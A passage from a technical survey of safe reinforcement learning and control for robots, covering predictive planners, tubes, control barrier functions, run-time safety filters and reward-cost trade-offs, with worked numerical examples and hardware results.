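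The network makes errors, so its set is unlikely to be exactly control invariant. The *receding constraint* makes the planner less dependent on exact invariance. Suppose the 45th state of a plan lies in the set. After one step, that state is only 44 steps away, so a plan that reaches the set at step 44 must exist, and the planner requires this. It also tries to get the new plan's final state into the set. If it succeeds, the requirement moves to that final state. If it keeps failing until no steps remain, the arm follows a separate stopping movement. The proof of recursive feasibility requires only that, from any state in the set, the arm can be back in the set after a fixed number of steps no larger than the horizon.

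In the main test, the simulated arm had to move its gripper to a target close to a ball and the floor, from 400 starting positions. A run failed if the gripper hit an obstacle or a joint reached its limit. With a 15-step horizon and no final condition, almost 70 per cent of runs failed. Plans that ended at rest never failed, but with a 45-step horizon they scored over 30 per cent worse on the task than the best movement computed for the whole run. With the learned set, this loss was about 15 to 18 per cent, and the receding constraint failed in fewer than 2 per cent of runs once the margin exceeded 30 per cent. Larger margins made the arm abort and retry more often, usually when it was far from the target.

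The new methods had some advantage in the comparison, because only they could reject a faulty solution and reuse the previous plan. To save time, the software performs just one round of optimisation per step, so a solution may break its constraints. The arm's controller then checks joint limits and collisions, but not the learned set, because that check caused many unnecessary aborts. The theorem's conditions therefore don't hold exactly, so it doesn't guarantee the low failure rate seen in the experiments.

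Computing time was also tight. The arm needs a solution every 5 ms, and with the receding constraint, 99 per cent of solutions took at most 4.78 ms. At 200 solutions a second, the remaining 1 per cent could mean two late solutions every second. The stopping movement took less than 5 ms to compute in all but about one of 423 cases.

### Margins for uncertainty

So far we have assumed that the planner has the robot's exact position. Suppose instead that the error in this position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. A *chance constraint* limits the robot's probability of crossing the wall to at most $\delta$. A normal variable exceeds its average by more than 2.326 standard deviations 1 per cent of the time, so limiting the risk at one step to 1 per cent ($\delta=0.01$) requires a margin of $2.326\times0.05\approx0.116$ m.

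With that margin at each of 20 steps, the robot could cross the wall in up to 20 per cent of plans. To keep the risk for the whole plan at 1 per cent, the planner can give each step a twentieth of that risk, or 0.05 per cent, because the probability of at least one crossing is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step. The margin is then $3.29\times0.05\approx0.165$ m.

The sum is a cautious estimate when errors persist. If a badly calibrated sensor is wrong by the same amount at all 20 steps, 0.116 m would be enough. But the 1 per cent covers only one plan. A robot that takes ten steps a second for ten minutes takes 6,000 steps, and sharing the risk among all of them requires about 0.23 m. The margin grows slowly because large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. A slipping wheel or a camera that loses track of the robot can produce large errors far more often, and then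 a margin calculated this way is too small.

Robust MPC, often called *tube MPC*, plans for the worst case instead. It assumes that the disturbance at each step never exceeds a known bound. Suppose each step can leave the robot up to 0.02 m from where the model predicts. If the robot followed a fixed list of commands, these deviations could add up to 0.4 m after 20 steps. But robots measure their position and correct their course, and if the robot removes half of its deviation at each step, the total never exceeds $0.02+0.01+0.005+\dots=0.04$ m. The planner surrounds the planned path with a tube that extends 0.04 m on each side and keeps the whole tube clear of the wall.

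Corrections also use some of the robot's actuator capacity. If the planner reserves 0.2 m/s² of braking for them, the plan can use only 1.8 m/s², and the stopping distance rises from 1.0 to 1.11 m. Large margins and reserves can leave no feasible plan, in which case the robot may stay still.

A tube guarantees protection against every disturbance within the bound, but not against larger ones. If disturbances have no bound, as with a normal distribution, there may be no set in which the robot can be guaranteed to stay forever. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses sets in which the robot can stay for $N$ steps with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. This guarantee weakens over time, because the robot runs the same risk again in every further $N$ steps.

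### Planning while the model is still learning

A tube requires a bound on the model's error. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, estimate one from data that the robot collects as it learns. Engineers supply a rough physical model, a small safe region and a backup controller that keeps the robot inside that region. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, learns the difference between the rough model and the real dynamics. The planner then works as follows:

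1. It computes an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that should contain the robot's next state.
2. It predicts the following step from the whole ellipsoid instead of a single point, and repeats this to the end of the plan. Uncertainty enlarges the ellipsoids, and planned corrections shrink them.
3. It accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid respects the limits and the last one lies inside the safe region.
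4. The robot carries out the first command. If the planner finds no new plan at the next step, the robot continues with the old one and switches to the backup controller at the end.

The fourth step replaces recursive feasibility, because if no new plan exists, the robot can still follow the old one back to safety. Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot stays within its limits at all times. The proof assumes that the model error is a smooth function whose complexity has a known bound.

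Koller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright while the planner explored the states where its model was most uncertain. The rough model used too low a mass and ignored friction. With a one-step plan, the pendulum could go only one step outside its safe region, so there was soon little new data to collect. Four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region, which slowed exploration until the model had improved. A longer horizon helped the robot at the wall, whose model was exact, but it can hurt when errors build up. The pendulum tests don't check the proven guarantee, because they replaced the theoretical width of the confidence range, which can be too cautious, with a fixed value of 2.

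A short, careful plan is also poorly suited to the task itself. A car needs only a short plan to return to the centre of its lane, but it needs a longer one to prepare for a bend. Koller and colleagues therefore plan two paths that share their first command. One returns to the safe region, and the other looks further ahead without a safety guarantee. In the pendulum tests, planning both paths gathered more information at every horizon longer than one step.

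*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) prevents model updates from invalidating a plan already under way by keeping a set of all models that still fit the data. New data can only remove models from this set, and the paper assumes that the safe set never shrinks as a result. A plan that was safe under all the earlier models is therefore safe under the remaining ones. This argument holds only if the real robot matches one of the original models.

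### Planning from camera images

When a robot sees the world only through a camera, nobody can write down $f$. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, train a world model that compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how they change, along with the reward and the cost. One version of SafeDreamer plans by trial and error inside this model:

1. Draw 500 random sequences of 15 commands.
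2. Predict the reward and cost of each sequence.
3. If enough sequences meet the cost limit, keep those with the highest reward among them. Otherwise, keep those with the lowest cost.
4. Draw new sequences similar to the ones kept, repeat for six rounds, and carry out the first command of the result.

This takes 45,000 predictions per decision. Unlike the planner at the wall, SafeDreamer always produces a command, even if every sequence breaks the limit.

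SafeDreamer checks a short plan against a limit for the whole run by multiplying the plan's average cost per step by the number of steps in the run. In a 1,000-step run, one collision in a 15-step plan scales to about 67, far above the limit of 2 that Huang and colleagues used for most tasks. A limit of zero would reject almost every plan, because the learned model predicts a slightly positive cost even in safe states.

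This test doesn't cover hazards after the fifteenth step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can miss them. Even a planner with an exact model, the simulator itself, struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles, which they attribute to its limited horizon and lack of a cost critic. Another version of SafeDreamer adds a critic to estimate the cost beyond the end of the plan. The critic plays a similar role to the final condition in MPC, but its estimate is learned and provides no guarantee.

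Because planning is slow, Huang and colleagues also used the world model to train an ordinary policy. This policy, not the planner, achieved the paper's headline result, a 94.3 per cent lower cost than earlier methods at a similar reward. The planner earned more reward among moving obstacles, while the policy was better at pushing a box, which required wedging the robot into a gap. All the tests were in simulation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) uses stricter versions of two similar navigation tasks, in which the first violation ends the run.

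In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) combine a world model with tubes. They measure the model's prediction errors on recorded movements it was not trained on, and use a high percentile of these errors as the bound for each step. This technique, conformal prediction, doesn't require errors to follow a normal distribution. As in the margin example, they divide the permitted risk equally among the steps, which requires a lot of data. For a 1 per cent risk over 20 steps, the bound is infinite with fewer than 1,999 recorded transitions, and with exactly 1,999 it equals the largest error among them.

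A second network predicts from the compressed image whether a state breaks a constraint, and Nath and colleagues calibrate its threshold the same way. Training it requires labeled images, and the labels came from the simulator's definition of the constraint.

The guarantee holds only if errors in use resemble those in the recordings. This is hard to ensure because the planner may send the robot to places that the recordings hardly cover. Nath and colleagues collect varied recordings and keep plans within the region that the data cover, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it. The paper also shows a robot moving a rope towards a target position, but the planner in that run didn't use the tubes, so the run isn't evidence for the guarantee.

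### Tests on real arms

There is still limited evidence of how these planners perform on hardware. Lunardi and colleagues ran the receding constraint on a real six-joint arm. The computation needed to find a safe set grows exponentially with the number of joints, so they developed a version that covers only some of the joints and requires the others to be at rest in a fixed position when the plan reaches the set.

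*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes tests on a Flexiv Rizon 10s, a seven-joint arm. The planner constrains a learned value that indicates whether the arm can stay safe. The researchers trained this value for a load of 6.8 kg, but the arm carried 7.5 kg including the coupling, about 10 per cent more. They report that the mismatch didn't affect performance.

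However, they also tightened the speed limits and heavily penalised rapid movement to protect people and equipment. All three methods in the test then kept similar average distances from the obstacle and the goal. Slow movement makes the problem much easier, since halving a robot's speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter. The test is evidence that the planner tolerates a small modelling error at low speed, but it provides little evidence about which method is safer. The arm also planned every 0.05 s. A robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 10 cm between plans at that rate, compared with 1 cm at the rate Lunardi and colleagues used.

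### Planning or a trained policy?

A planner and a trained policy do much of their computing at different times.

| | MPC with equations for the robot | Planning in a learned model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for each decision | An optimisation problem, typically just under 5 ms for the simulated Z1 | 45,000 predictions in SafeDreamer | One pass through a neural network |
| Need for a model | While the robot runs | While the robot runs, after training on data | Usually only during training |
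| What it assures | Every step stays within limits if the model, error bounds and final set are right | A bound on risk if errors match the calibration data; no guarantee in SafeDreamer | At best, an average cost within the limit |

An engineer can lower the permitted speed in a planner by changing one number, while a policy usually needs more training. But the planner's final condition may also depend on the limits. The learned set for the Z1 takes the ball and the floor into account, so moving the ball would require a new set and perhaps another ten hours of computing. Another advantage of planning is that failure to find a solution gives an early warning of trouble, whereas a policy outputs a command in every state, however dangerous.

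A policy is often more practical when the dynamics are hard to model, as with walking robots that slip and strike uneven ground, or when decisions must be fast. Wendl and colleagues also object that MPC methods with backup policies can keep a robot safe without guaranteeing that it learns to do its task nearly as well as possible. Their race car ran a trained policy, so it didn't have to solve a planning problem at every step. Engineers can also combine the two, as in predictive safety filters, where a policy proposes each command and a planner checks that a safe plan would still exist afterwards.

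## Can a run-time filter make an unsafe policy safe?

A safety filter checks each command just before it reaches the motors. If the command keeps the robot in its safe set, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest command that does. The policy needs no retraining, even if it was trained without constraints. But a filter enforces only the constraints it contains. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out, the filter's guarantee also depends on its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and its safe set. Filters differ mainly in how they represent that set.

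### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) $b(s)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a robot near a wall, $b$ could be the gap to the wall. The filter limits how fast $b$ may fall:

$$\dot b(s,a)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,b(s).$$

Here $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes under command $a$, and $\alpha$ is a rate constant that the engineer chooses. The closer the robot is to the edge, the lower its maximum allowed approach speed.

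Suppose the gap is 0.20 m and $\alpha$ is 5 per second. The gap may then shrink by at most $5\times0.20=1.0$ m/s. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s, but it leaves a speed of 0.8 m/s unchanged. At a gap of 0.10 m, the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the policy keeps outputting 1.5 m/s, the gap shrinks from 0.20 m to 1.6 cm in half a second but never reaches zero.

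With several motors, many commands can satisfy the condition, so the filter solves

$$\min_{a}\ \lVert a-a_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(s)^{\top}\big(f(s)+G(s)\,a\big)\ge-\alpha\,b(s),$$

where $f$ and $G$ describe the robot's motion, as in ATACOM, and $\nabla b$ is the direction in which $b$ rises fastest. This is a quadratic program, because the objective is a sum of squares and the constraint is linear in the command. Computers solve small ones in well under a millisecond. If the policy requests 1.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.6 m/s along it, the solution is 1.0 m/s towards the wall and still 0.6 m/s along it.

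A filter that updates only at intervals must also keep $b$ from falling by more than its current value in one step (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). With 50 updates a second and $\alpha=5$, each step can close at most a tenth of the gap. With $\alpha=100$, the filter would allow a step twice as long as the gap, and the robot could hit the wall.

The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. The robot in the previous section brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop from 1.0 m/s. If it is moving at 1.0 m/s when the gap is 0.20 m, it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s even under full braking. To stay within the speed limit as the gap shrinks, it would have to brake at 5 m/s², so the gap is not a valid barrier function for this robot with $\alpha=5$. Lowering $\alpha$ to 2 solves the problem at speeds up to 1.0 m/s, but the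 robot then starts to slow down 0.50 m from the wall, twice as far away as necessary. A barrier function that subtracts the stopping distance from the gap would be more exact. For a robot with many joints, such a function is hard to find, and Schoellig and colleagues note that it usually covers only part of the true safe set.

### Computing the safe set in advance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set by working backwards from failure. In simplified form, it has three steps:

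1. Mark every state that breaks a constraint.
2. Mark every state from which all available commands lead to a marked state. To allow for disturbances, also mark states from which the worst disturbance can force the robot into a marked state whatever it does.
3. Repeat until no new states qualify. The unmarked states are the safe set.

The robot then only has to look up a stored value for its current state. But the table can become too large, because each joint adds its angle and speed to the state. With 50 values for each, one joint needs 2,500 entries, three joints need about 16 billion, and a seven-joint arm needs about $6\times10^{23}$.

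Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, also do the heavy computation in advance. They use MPC offline to find all combinations of state and command that avoid both a violation and a "point of no return", after which a violation is inevitable. During training and use, a filter moves each unsafe command into this set. They argue that solving the MPC problem online is often too slow for fast control. They report successful exploration and stable learning on a laboratory machine with only one joint. A table of states and commands would have three dimensions for that joint and 21 for a seven-joint arm.

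A neural network can replace the table. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a critic $Q(s,a)$ to predict the worst harm that the robot will ever cause if it takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. If $h(s)$ measures harm, with positive values meaning a violation, the ideal critic satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The worst harm is either what is happening now or what will follow under the best next action. A second network learns to make the smallest change that brings a command's predicted harm down to zero or below.

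This approach does not need equations of motion. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a simulated 29-joint humanoid, which achieved a safety rate of 99.95 per cent while walking and avoiding a protected region. However, they describe the critic as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, and they gave only demonstrations on the real Unitree G1.

Learned filters can also fall well short of that rate. In their thesis *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) use a learned critic to accept a command, adjust it slightly or switch to a recovery policy. Their filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 59 to 29 per cent in one simulated maze and from 65 to 41 per cent in another. For a simulated arm reaching past an obstacle, it cut the share from 70 per cent to zero in 100 runs, though a true rate of about 3 per cent could also produce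 that result.

### Checking for a way out at every step

In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed the predictive safety filter to let any unmodified reinforcement learning algorithm train on a robot with constraints. The filter solves nearly the same problem as MPC, but its objective is to keep the first command as close as possible to the one the policy chose. The rest of the plan only has to bring the robot to a small safe set, such as standing still, without breaking a limit, so the filter doesn't need to compute the whole safe set.

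Suppose the robot that brakes at 2 m/s² is moving at 1.0 m/s, 0.30 m from the wall, and the policy commands it to keep that speed. The filter checks the command for the next 0.1 s. The command would leave a gap of 0.20 m, but the robot would need 0.25 m to stop, so the filter rejects it. The nearest acceptable command is to brake at about 0.95 m/s². The robot then covers 0.095 m during the step and ends it at 0.905 m/s with 0.205 m left, which is just enough to stop if it brakes fully from then on.

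Model predictive shielding is a simpler variant that simulates one fixed backup policy from the state the proposed command would lead to. If the simulation ends unsafely, it switches to the backup policy instead of searching for the nearest safe command. Here it would immediately brake at the full 2 m/s².

For a seven-joint arm and a 20-step plan, a predictive filter chooses 140 commands, far fewer numbers than a reachability table needs. But choosing them is a non-convex problem for most robots, so a solver may miss a safe plan or take too long. Lunardi and colleagues suggest using their MPC method as a filter for trained policies, though they still consider legged robots a challenge.

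| Filter | Work before use | Work at each step | Effect of adding joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Compute a value for every state on a grid | Look up the value | The grid grows exponentially |
| Control barrier function | Find a valid function | Solve a small optimisation problem | A valid function becomes harder to find |
| Predictive safety filter | Find a small safe final set | Plan several steps ahead | Each step of the plan has more commands |
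| Learned critic | Train on many safe and unsafe examples | Run neural networks | Practical for 29 joints in simulation, without a guarantee |

### A filter on a humanoid and an arm

The most detailed hardware results come from *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026). Its filter solves for joint accelerations, because limits on angle, speed, torque and self-collision are all linear in acceleration, and then converts them to torques using a model of the robot. One version keeps the torques as close as possible to the policy's, and the other keeps the accelerations as close as possible to those the policy's torques should produce.

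They tested both on a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy had been trained with Constraints as Terminations under limits on joint angle, torque and ankle collisions. The filter added limits on joint speed and on other self-collisions. It ran 400 times a second and took about 0.35 ms each time. The table shows violations per second on the real robot, in runs of about a minute.

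| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, closest torque | Filter, closest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version of the filter reduced total violations by 92 per cent, almost entirely by eliminating torque violations. Those are the easiest to prevent because the filter sets the torque. Clipping the policy's torques at the limit should also prevent them, but the hardware test didn't include that comparison. Joint-speed violations fell by only a quarter with the torque version and rose with the acceleration version.

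Muraccioli and colleagues counted violations across all joints but did not define when one violation ends and the next begins. If every reading above a limit counts as a violation, 0.80 per second is about one in 9,500 joint readings. If a violation is a whole period above the limit, each could last much longer than one reading. The rates also don't measure how far the joints exceeded their limits.

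The remaining violations come from errors in the model. To keep a joint below its speed limit, the filter must predict the acceleration that a torque will cause. The mass in the H1's description file differed from the real robot's by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the researchers could correct this only approximately. The filter also estimates outside forces from the robot's movement, and that estimate probably lags when a foot strikes the ground. If the error in acceleration never exceeds $\bar\delta$, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most $\bar\delta/\alpha$. With an error of 10 rad/s² and $\alpha=20$ per second, this maximum is 0.5 rad/s. In simulation, where the model was almost exact, both versions eliminated all violations.

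The second robot was a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm with a policy trained without safety constraints. When the researchers started the arm from an unfamiliar posture without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. Both versions of the filter kept the joint within its limit. The claim that the filter eliminated violations on the arm rests on this one scenario. In ordinary reaching movements, the filter did not measurably change the path.

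A humanoid can stay within these limits and still fall. In 200 simulated trials per controller with aggressive speed commands, every run of the unfiltered policy ended when the robot exceeded a joint limit or hit itself. With the filter, every run ended in a fall, after a median of about 3 seconds. Muraccioli and colleagues regard this as an improvement because the robot lasted about 20 per cent longer and stayed within its limits. But a fall may be more dangerous to someone standing nearby than those violations, and the filter had no constraint against falling.

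### Filters for large robot models

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, added an ATACOM layer to two large models that control robots from images and instructions. They first trained Octo, an open-source model, to imitate an air hockey expert. Although the demonstrations were safe, Octo alone heavily violated its constraints in simulation. With the layer, it scored about as often and violated no constraints in 500 episodes at each stage of training they tested. They report that the filtered policy also respected the constraints on a real KUKA arm and performed reasonably well.

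Imitating safe behaviour was therefore not enough. Small errors can take a robot into states the expert never visited, so the recordings don't show the correct response there.

The other model, π0, controlled a real Franka arm that picked up fruit and balls and put them in a box. Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, all the recorded movements were safe and the average success rate was similar. The layer improved success on the easiest task, because an arm that doesn't hit the table can line up its grip better. π0 made 15 decisions a second, while the layer updated 60 times a second to keep up with the arm's movement.

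ATACOM needs an equation for each constraint, which camera images don't provide. Tölle and colleagues therefore used an image-segmentation model and depth cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. They covered the arm with imaginary spheres and required each sphere to stay outside a box around each obstacle, drawing the boxes by hand to make the tests reliable. The guarantee applies only to the boxes, so the arm could still hit any part of an obstacle outside a box.

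A filter could instead define its safe set on the compressed representation that a world model learns from images. It could then cover hazards that are hard to describe with a box, such as a spill. Nath and colleagues' planner already checks predicted representations for violations, and a filter could check a policy's commands the same way. But as with the full mug and the laptop, it would miss any hazard that depends on details the compression discarded.

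### When no command is safe

A filter can't choose the nearest safe command if no safe command exists. This can happen when a push has moved the robot out of its safe set or when two constraints conflict. In the earlier example, the barrier condition requires braking at 5 m/s² but the motors can provide only 2 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution.

Muraccioli and colleagues encountered this problem when the simulated H1 walked on uneven ground. The torque version had no solution about 5 per cent of the time, and the acceleration version about 11 per cent. In those cases, they tried either making the motors resist all movement or returning control to the policy with its torques clipped. Neither significantly changed how long the robot stayed up. Resisting movement is usually sensible for an arm on a table, but a walking robot may need to move its legs quickly to avoid a fall.

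Engineers can also let the filter violate a constraint but penalize the violation. Schoellig and colleagues describe adding a slack variable $\varepsilon\ge0$ to each limit, so that $g\le0$ becomes $g\le\varepsilon$, and adding $\lambda_1\varepsilon+\lambda_2\varepsilon^2$ to the objective. In convex problems, a large enough $\lambda_1$ ensures that the filter uses slack only when the original problem has no solution. In the braking example, the slack would be at least 3 m/s², and with a large enough penalty the robot would brake as hard as it can. Engineers can also penalize some violations more than others. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest prioritizing limits on collisions and joint angles over limits on torque and joint speed.

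Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, extend this idea to predictive filters, which can fail to find a feasible plan after even a small model error. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution. They prove that following that solution brings the system back towards the states where the original filter works, and demonstrate this in numerical examples. The robot may violate its constraints during this recovery.

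Zhang and colleagues' filter needs no separate recovery mode. It learns to minimise

$$\lVert a-a_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ Q(s,a)+\delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ is a large weight. If some action is safe, the second term can be zero, and the filter stays close to the policy's request. If none is, the second term dominates, and the filter chooses an action with nearly the least predicted harm. The excess over the minimum is at most $D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions. For 29 commands that each range from −1 to 1, $D^2=116$. If $\lambda$ is 1,000 and harm is the depth of intrusion in metres, the bound is about 12 cm, and errors in the critic could add to this.

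In a test of the method, a simulated humanoid was pushed while standing next to a protected region that represented a person. After a light push, the robot kept its balance and stayed clear of the region. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. It wasn't rewarded for falling that way, but the harm function covered only the protected region, so falling elsewhere counted as harmless. If a second person stood on the other side, the engineers would have to include them in the harm function too.

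### Training the policy with the filter in place

A filter minimises the change to the current command, not the later loss of task performance. If a policy heads straight for a goal behind an obstacle, the filter may stop the robot at the obstacle and keep it there. A policy trained with the filter can learn to go around the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues train their task policy this way, using only the task reward. With a perfect filter, the best policy they could find would also be the best one that respects the constraint. Their learned filter isn't perfect, but their humanoid kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward while walking.

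Training with a filter creates a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. At a gap of 0.20 m, the filter changes requests for 1.1, 1.5 and 3.0 m/s to 1.0 m/s, so they all earn the same reward. If the best speed is 0.7 m/s, a policy that requests 1.5 m/s earns no more by requesting 1.4 m/s, so the reward gives training no signal to lower the request towards 0.7 m/s.

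The effect depends on where the filter sits in training. An engineer can treat it as part of the environment, so that the critic learns the value of each *requested* command. A perfect critic would then assign the same value to every request from 1.0 m/s upwards. The engineer can also treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculate how the filtered command changes with the request. Above 1.0 m/s it doesn't change, so this part of the training signal is exactly zero. The first arrangement is often more forgiving in practice, because small errors in the critic can still provide some slope.

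The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for needing the filter, for example by $w$ times the squared distance between the requested and filtered commands. With $w=1$, the penalty is 0.25 for a request of 1.5 m/s and 0.16 for a request of 1.4 m/s. This encourages the policy to reduce its request to 1.0 m/s, and below that, the ordinary reward can guide it to 0.7 m/s.

Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements on four simulated tasks, including balancing a drone and steering around obstacles. With one algorithm, whose policy always chooses the same action in a given state, building the filter into the policy often did worse and sometimes failed to converge. Adding a suitable penalty fixed this, and the built-in filter then matched or beat the alternative. With another algorithm, whose policy is partly random, the two arrangements were equivalent. The penalty's weight still had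 to be chosen carefully. Large penalties in the reward made performance much worse on a pendulum task, and penalties slightly reduced the partly random policy's performance on the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the unsafe region.

A penalty can also make the policy less dependent on its filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) prove that, for linear systems, training with a predictive filter and a suitable penalty allows an optimal policy that is safe without the filter. They illustrate the method in a simplified drone simulation. Without such a penalty, a policy may learn to request 3.0 m/s at every wall because the filter has always reduced it to a safe speed. If an engineer later removed or loosened the filter, the robot would be more dangerous than the training results suggest.

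## How much task performance do constraints cost?

A constraint rules out some policies, so it can't raise the best reward available to a robot and often lowers it. For the arm that works beside people, a limit of 0.10 contacts per run lowers the best expected reward from 10 to 7.78. In practice a robot can lose more than that, because training may make it more cautious than the limit requires or miss the best policy within the limit.

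### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve gives the best reward attainable at each limit $d$:

$$V(d)=\max_{\pi:\,J_c(\pi)\le d}J(\pi).$$

As described earlier, the arm's best reward rises in a straight line from 6 at a limit of 0.02 to 10 at a limit of 0.20. No policy meets a limit below 0.02. Above 0.20, the best reward stays at 10, so the constraint does not reduce reward. The best reward never falls as the limit loosens, because every policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one.

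Suppose two methods train the arm with a limit of 0.10 contacts per run. Method A earns 7.5 with 0.10 contacts, and method B earns 6.89 with 0.06. Although A earns more, B has found an optimal policy for a stricter limit than it was given, because no policy can earn more than 6.89 with 0.06 contacts. By loosening B's setting, an engineer might get 7.78, the most that any policy can earn with 0.10 contacts. A already makes 0.10 contacts per run and earns 0.28 less than this maximum.

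One result *dominates* another if it has at least as much reward and no more cost, and is better on at least one of the two. The results that no other result dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. In the HalfCheetah comparison described earlier, PID control earned more reward than CSPO but also had a higher cost, so neither dominates the other and neither method is clearly better.

### Measurements at more than one limit

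Nobody knows the true curve for a complicated robot. Researchers can estimate it by training at several limits, but most benchmark tables use just one. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven cost-aware methods on eight simulated tasks in *CRAX*, with a cost limit of 25. They normally trained each method ten times per task and tested each final policy in 128 runs. A method won a task if it earned the highest reward with a cost below 25, and no method dominated across the tasks. This rule ranks a policy with a cost of 24.9 above one with a cost of 5 and slightly less reward, but excludes a policy with a cost of 25.1.

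Tomilin and colleagues also varied the limit in separate tests. Such sweeps need a lot of computing, since five limits with ten repeats each take 50 training runs per method and task. Their simulator makes this more practical because policies train up to 200 times faster in it than in comparable benchmarks that run on CPUs.

Li and colleagues, who learn costs from comparisons between runs, measured reward under two cost limits on each of two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their main tests set the limit at 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. They then repeated both with a limit of 20. Each cell shows the reward, then the cost.

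| Task and limit | Policy trained on the true cost | Policy trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Push, limit 35 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 |
| Push, limit 20 | 1.81 / 19.82 | 1.77 / 20.66 |
| Button, limit 40 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 |
| Button, limit 20 | 2.62 / 18.50 | 1.78 / 19.10 |

With the true cost, halving the limit for Button cut the reward by 71 per cent. Lowering the limit for Push by 43 per cent cut the reward by 62 per cent and shrank the difference between the two policies from 1.57 points to 0.04. Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform limit makes the methods indistinguishable, which they use to justify a separate limit for each task. Separate limits are sensible for comparing algorithms, but a warehouse can't accept twice as many collisions because its robot has a harder job, so the results under the stricter limits may be closer to what a buyer needs to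 know.

Some of the lost reward comes from training rather than from the constraint itself. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suggest that this happens because the Lagrange multiplier oscillates and because a reward critic trained mostly on unsafe behaviour may give poor estimates for safe behaviour. When the cost critic predicts that an action is over the limit, their method samples nearby actions, picks one with a lower predicted cost and trains the policy towards it. They report far fewer violations in simulation, with similar or better rewards. This kind of improvement moves a policy closer to the best achievable trade-off between reward and safety, but does not change that trade-off.

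Another way to trace a frontier is to vary a method's settings. *SHAPO* (2026) varies the initial value of the Lagrange multiplier and reports that adding its change to the policy update improved the frontier in every setting tested. It also reports that the original and modified methods both reduced the average cost, but only the modified ones consistently reduced the cost of the worst runs, which a curve of average costs would not show.

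### Slowing only the movements towards a wall

The safety layer ATACOM, which lets a robot choose only among safe movements, can reduce task performance more than safety requires. In the earlier example, an arm 1 cm from a wall could approach it at only 0.10 m/s. The original controller applies the same reduction to movement *away* from the wall, which does not make the arm safer. If the policy commands 1 m/s, the arm needs 0.25 s to retreat from 1 cm to 10 cm, instead of 0.09 s.

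Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this restriction. At each step, their version works as follows:

1. It cancels any drift towards a limit, for example from momentum.
2. It calculates whether the policy's action would bring the robot closer to each limit.
3. It ignores the limits that the action moves away from, and applies the usual ATACOM correction for the others.

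With an exact model, the guarantee is the same as before, because the change affects only movements that were already safe.

The experiments simulated a seven-joint arm and a simpler three-joint arm playing air hockey, and a drone following a target around an obstacle. Each version had 15 training runs. Directional constraints led to faster learning in every task and better final performance overall. The benefit was especially clear for the seven-joint arm, which scored more often and hit the puck faster. Constraint violations were close to zero with both versions, and generally no more frequent with directional constraints except early in training. The faster arm may still cross a limit slightly because the controller's model leaves out the motor torques.

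The original layer performed worse than the directional method without being any safer. Unconstrained policies for the drone and for one version of the simpler arm task outperformed the directional method by breaking the limits, but only by a small margin. In the other version of the simpler arm task, the unconstrained policy ended up safe anyway, so the limits did not reduce performance.

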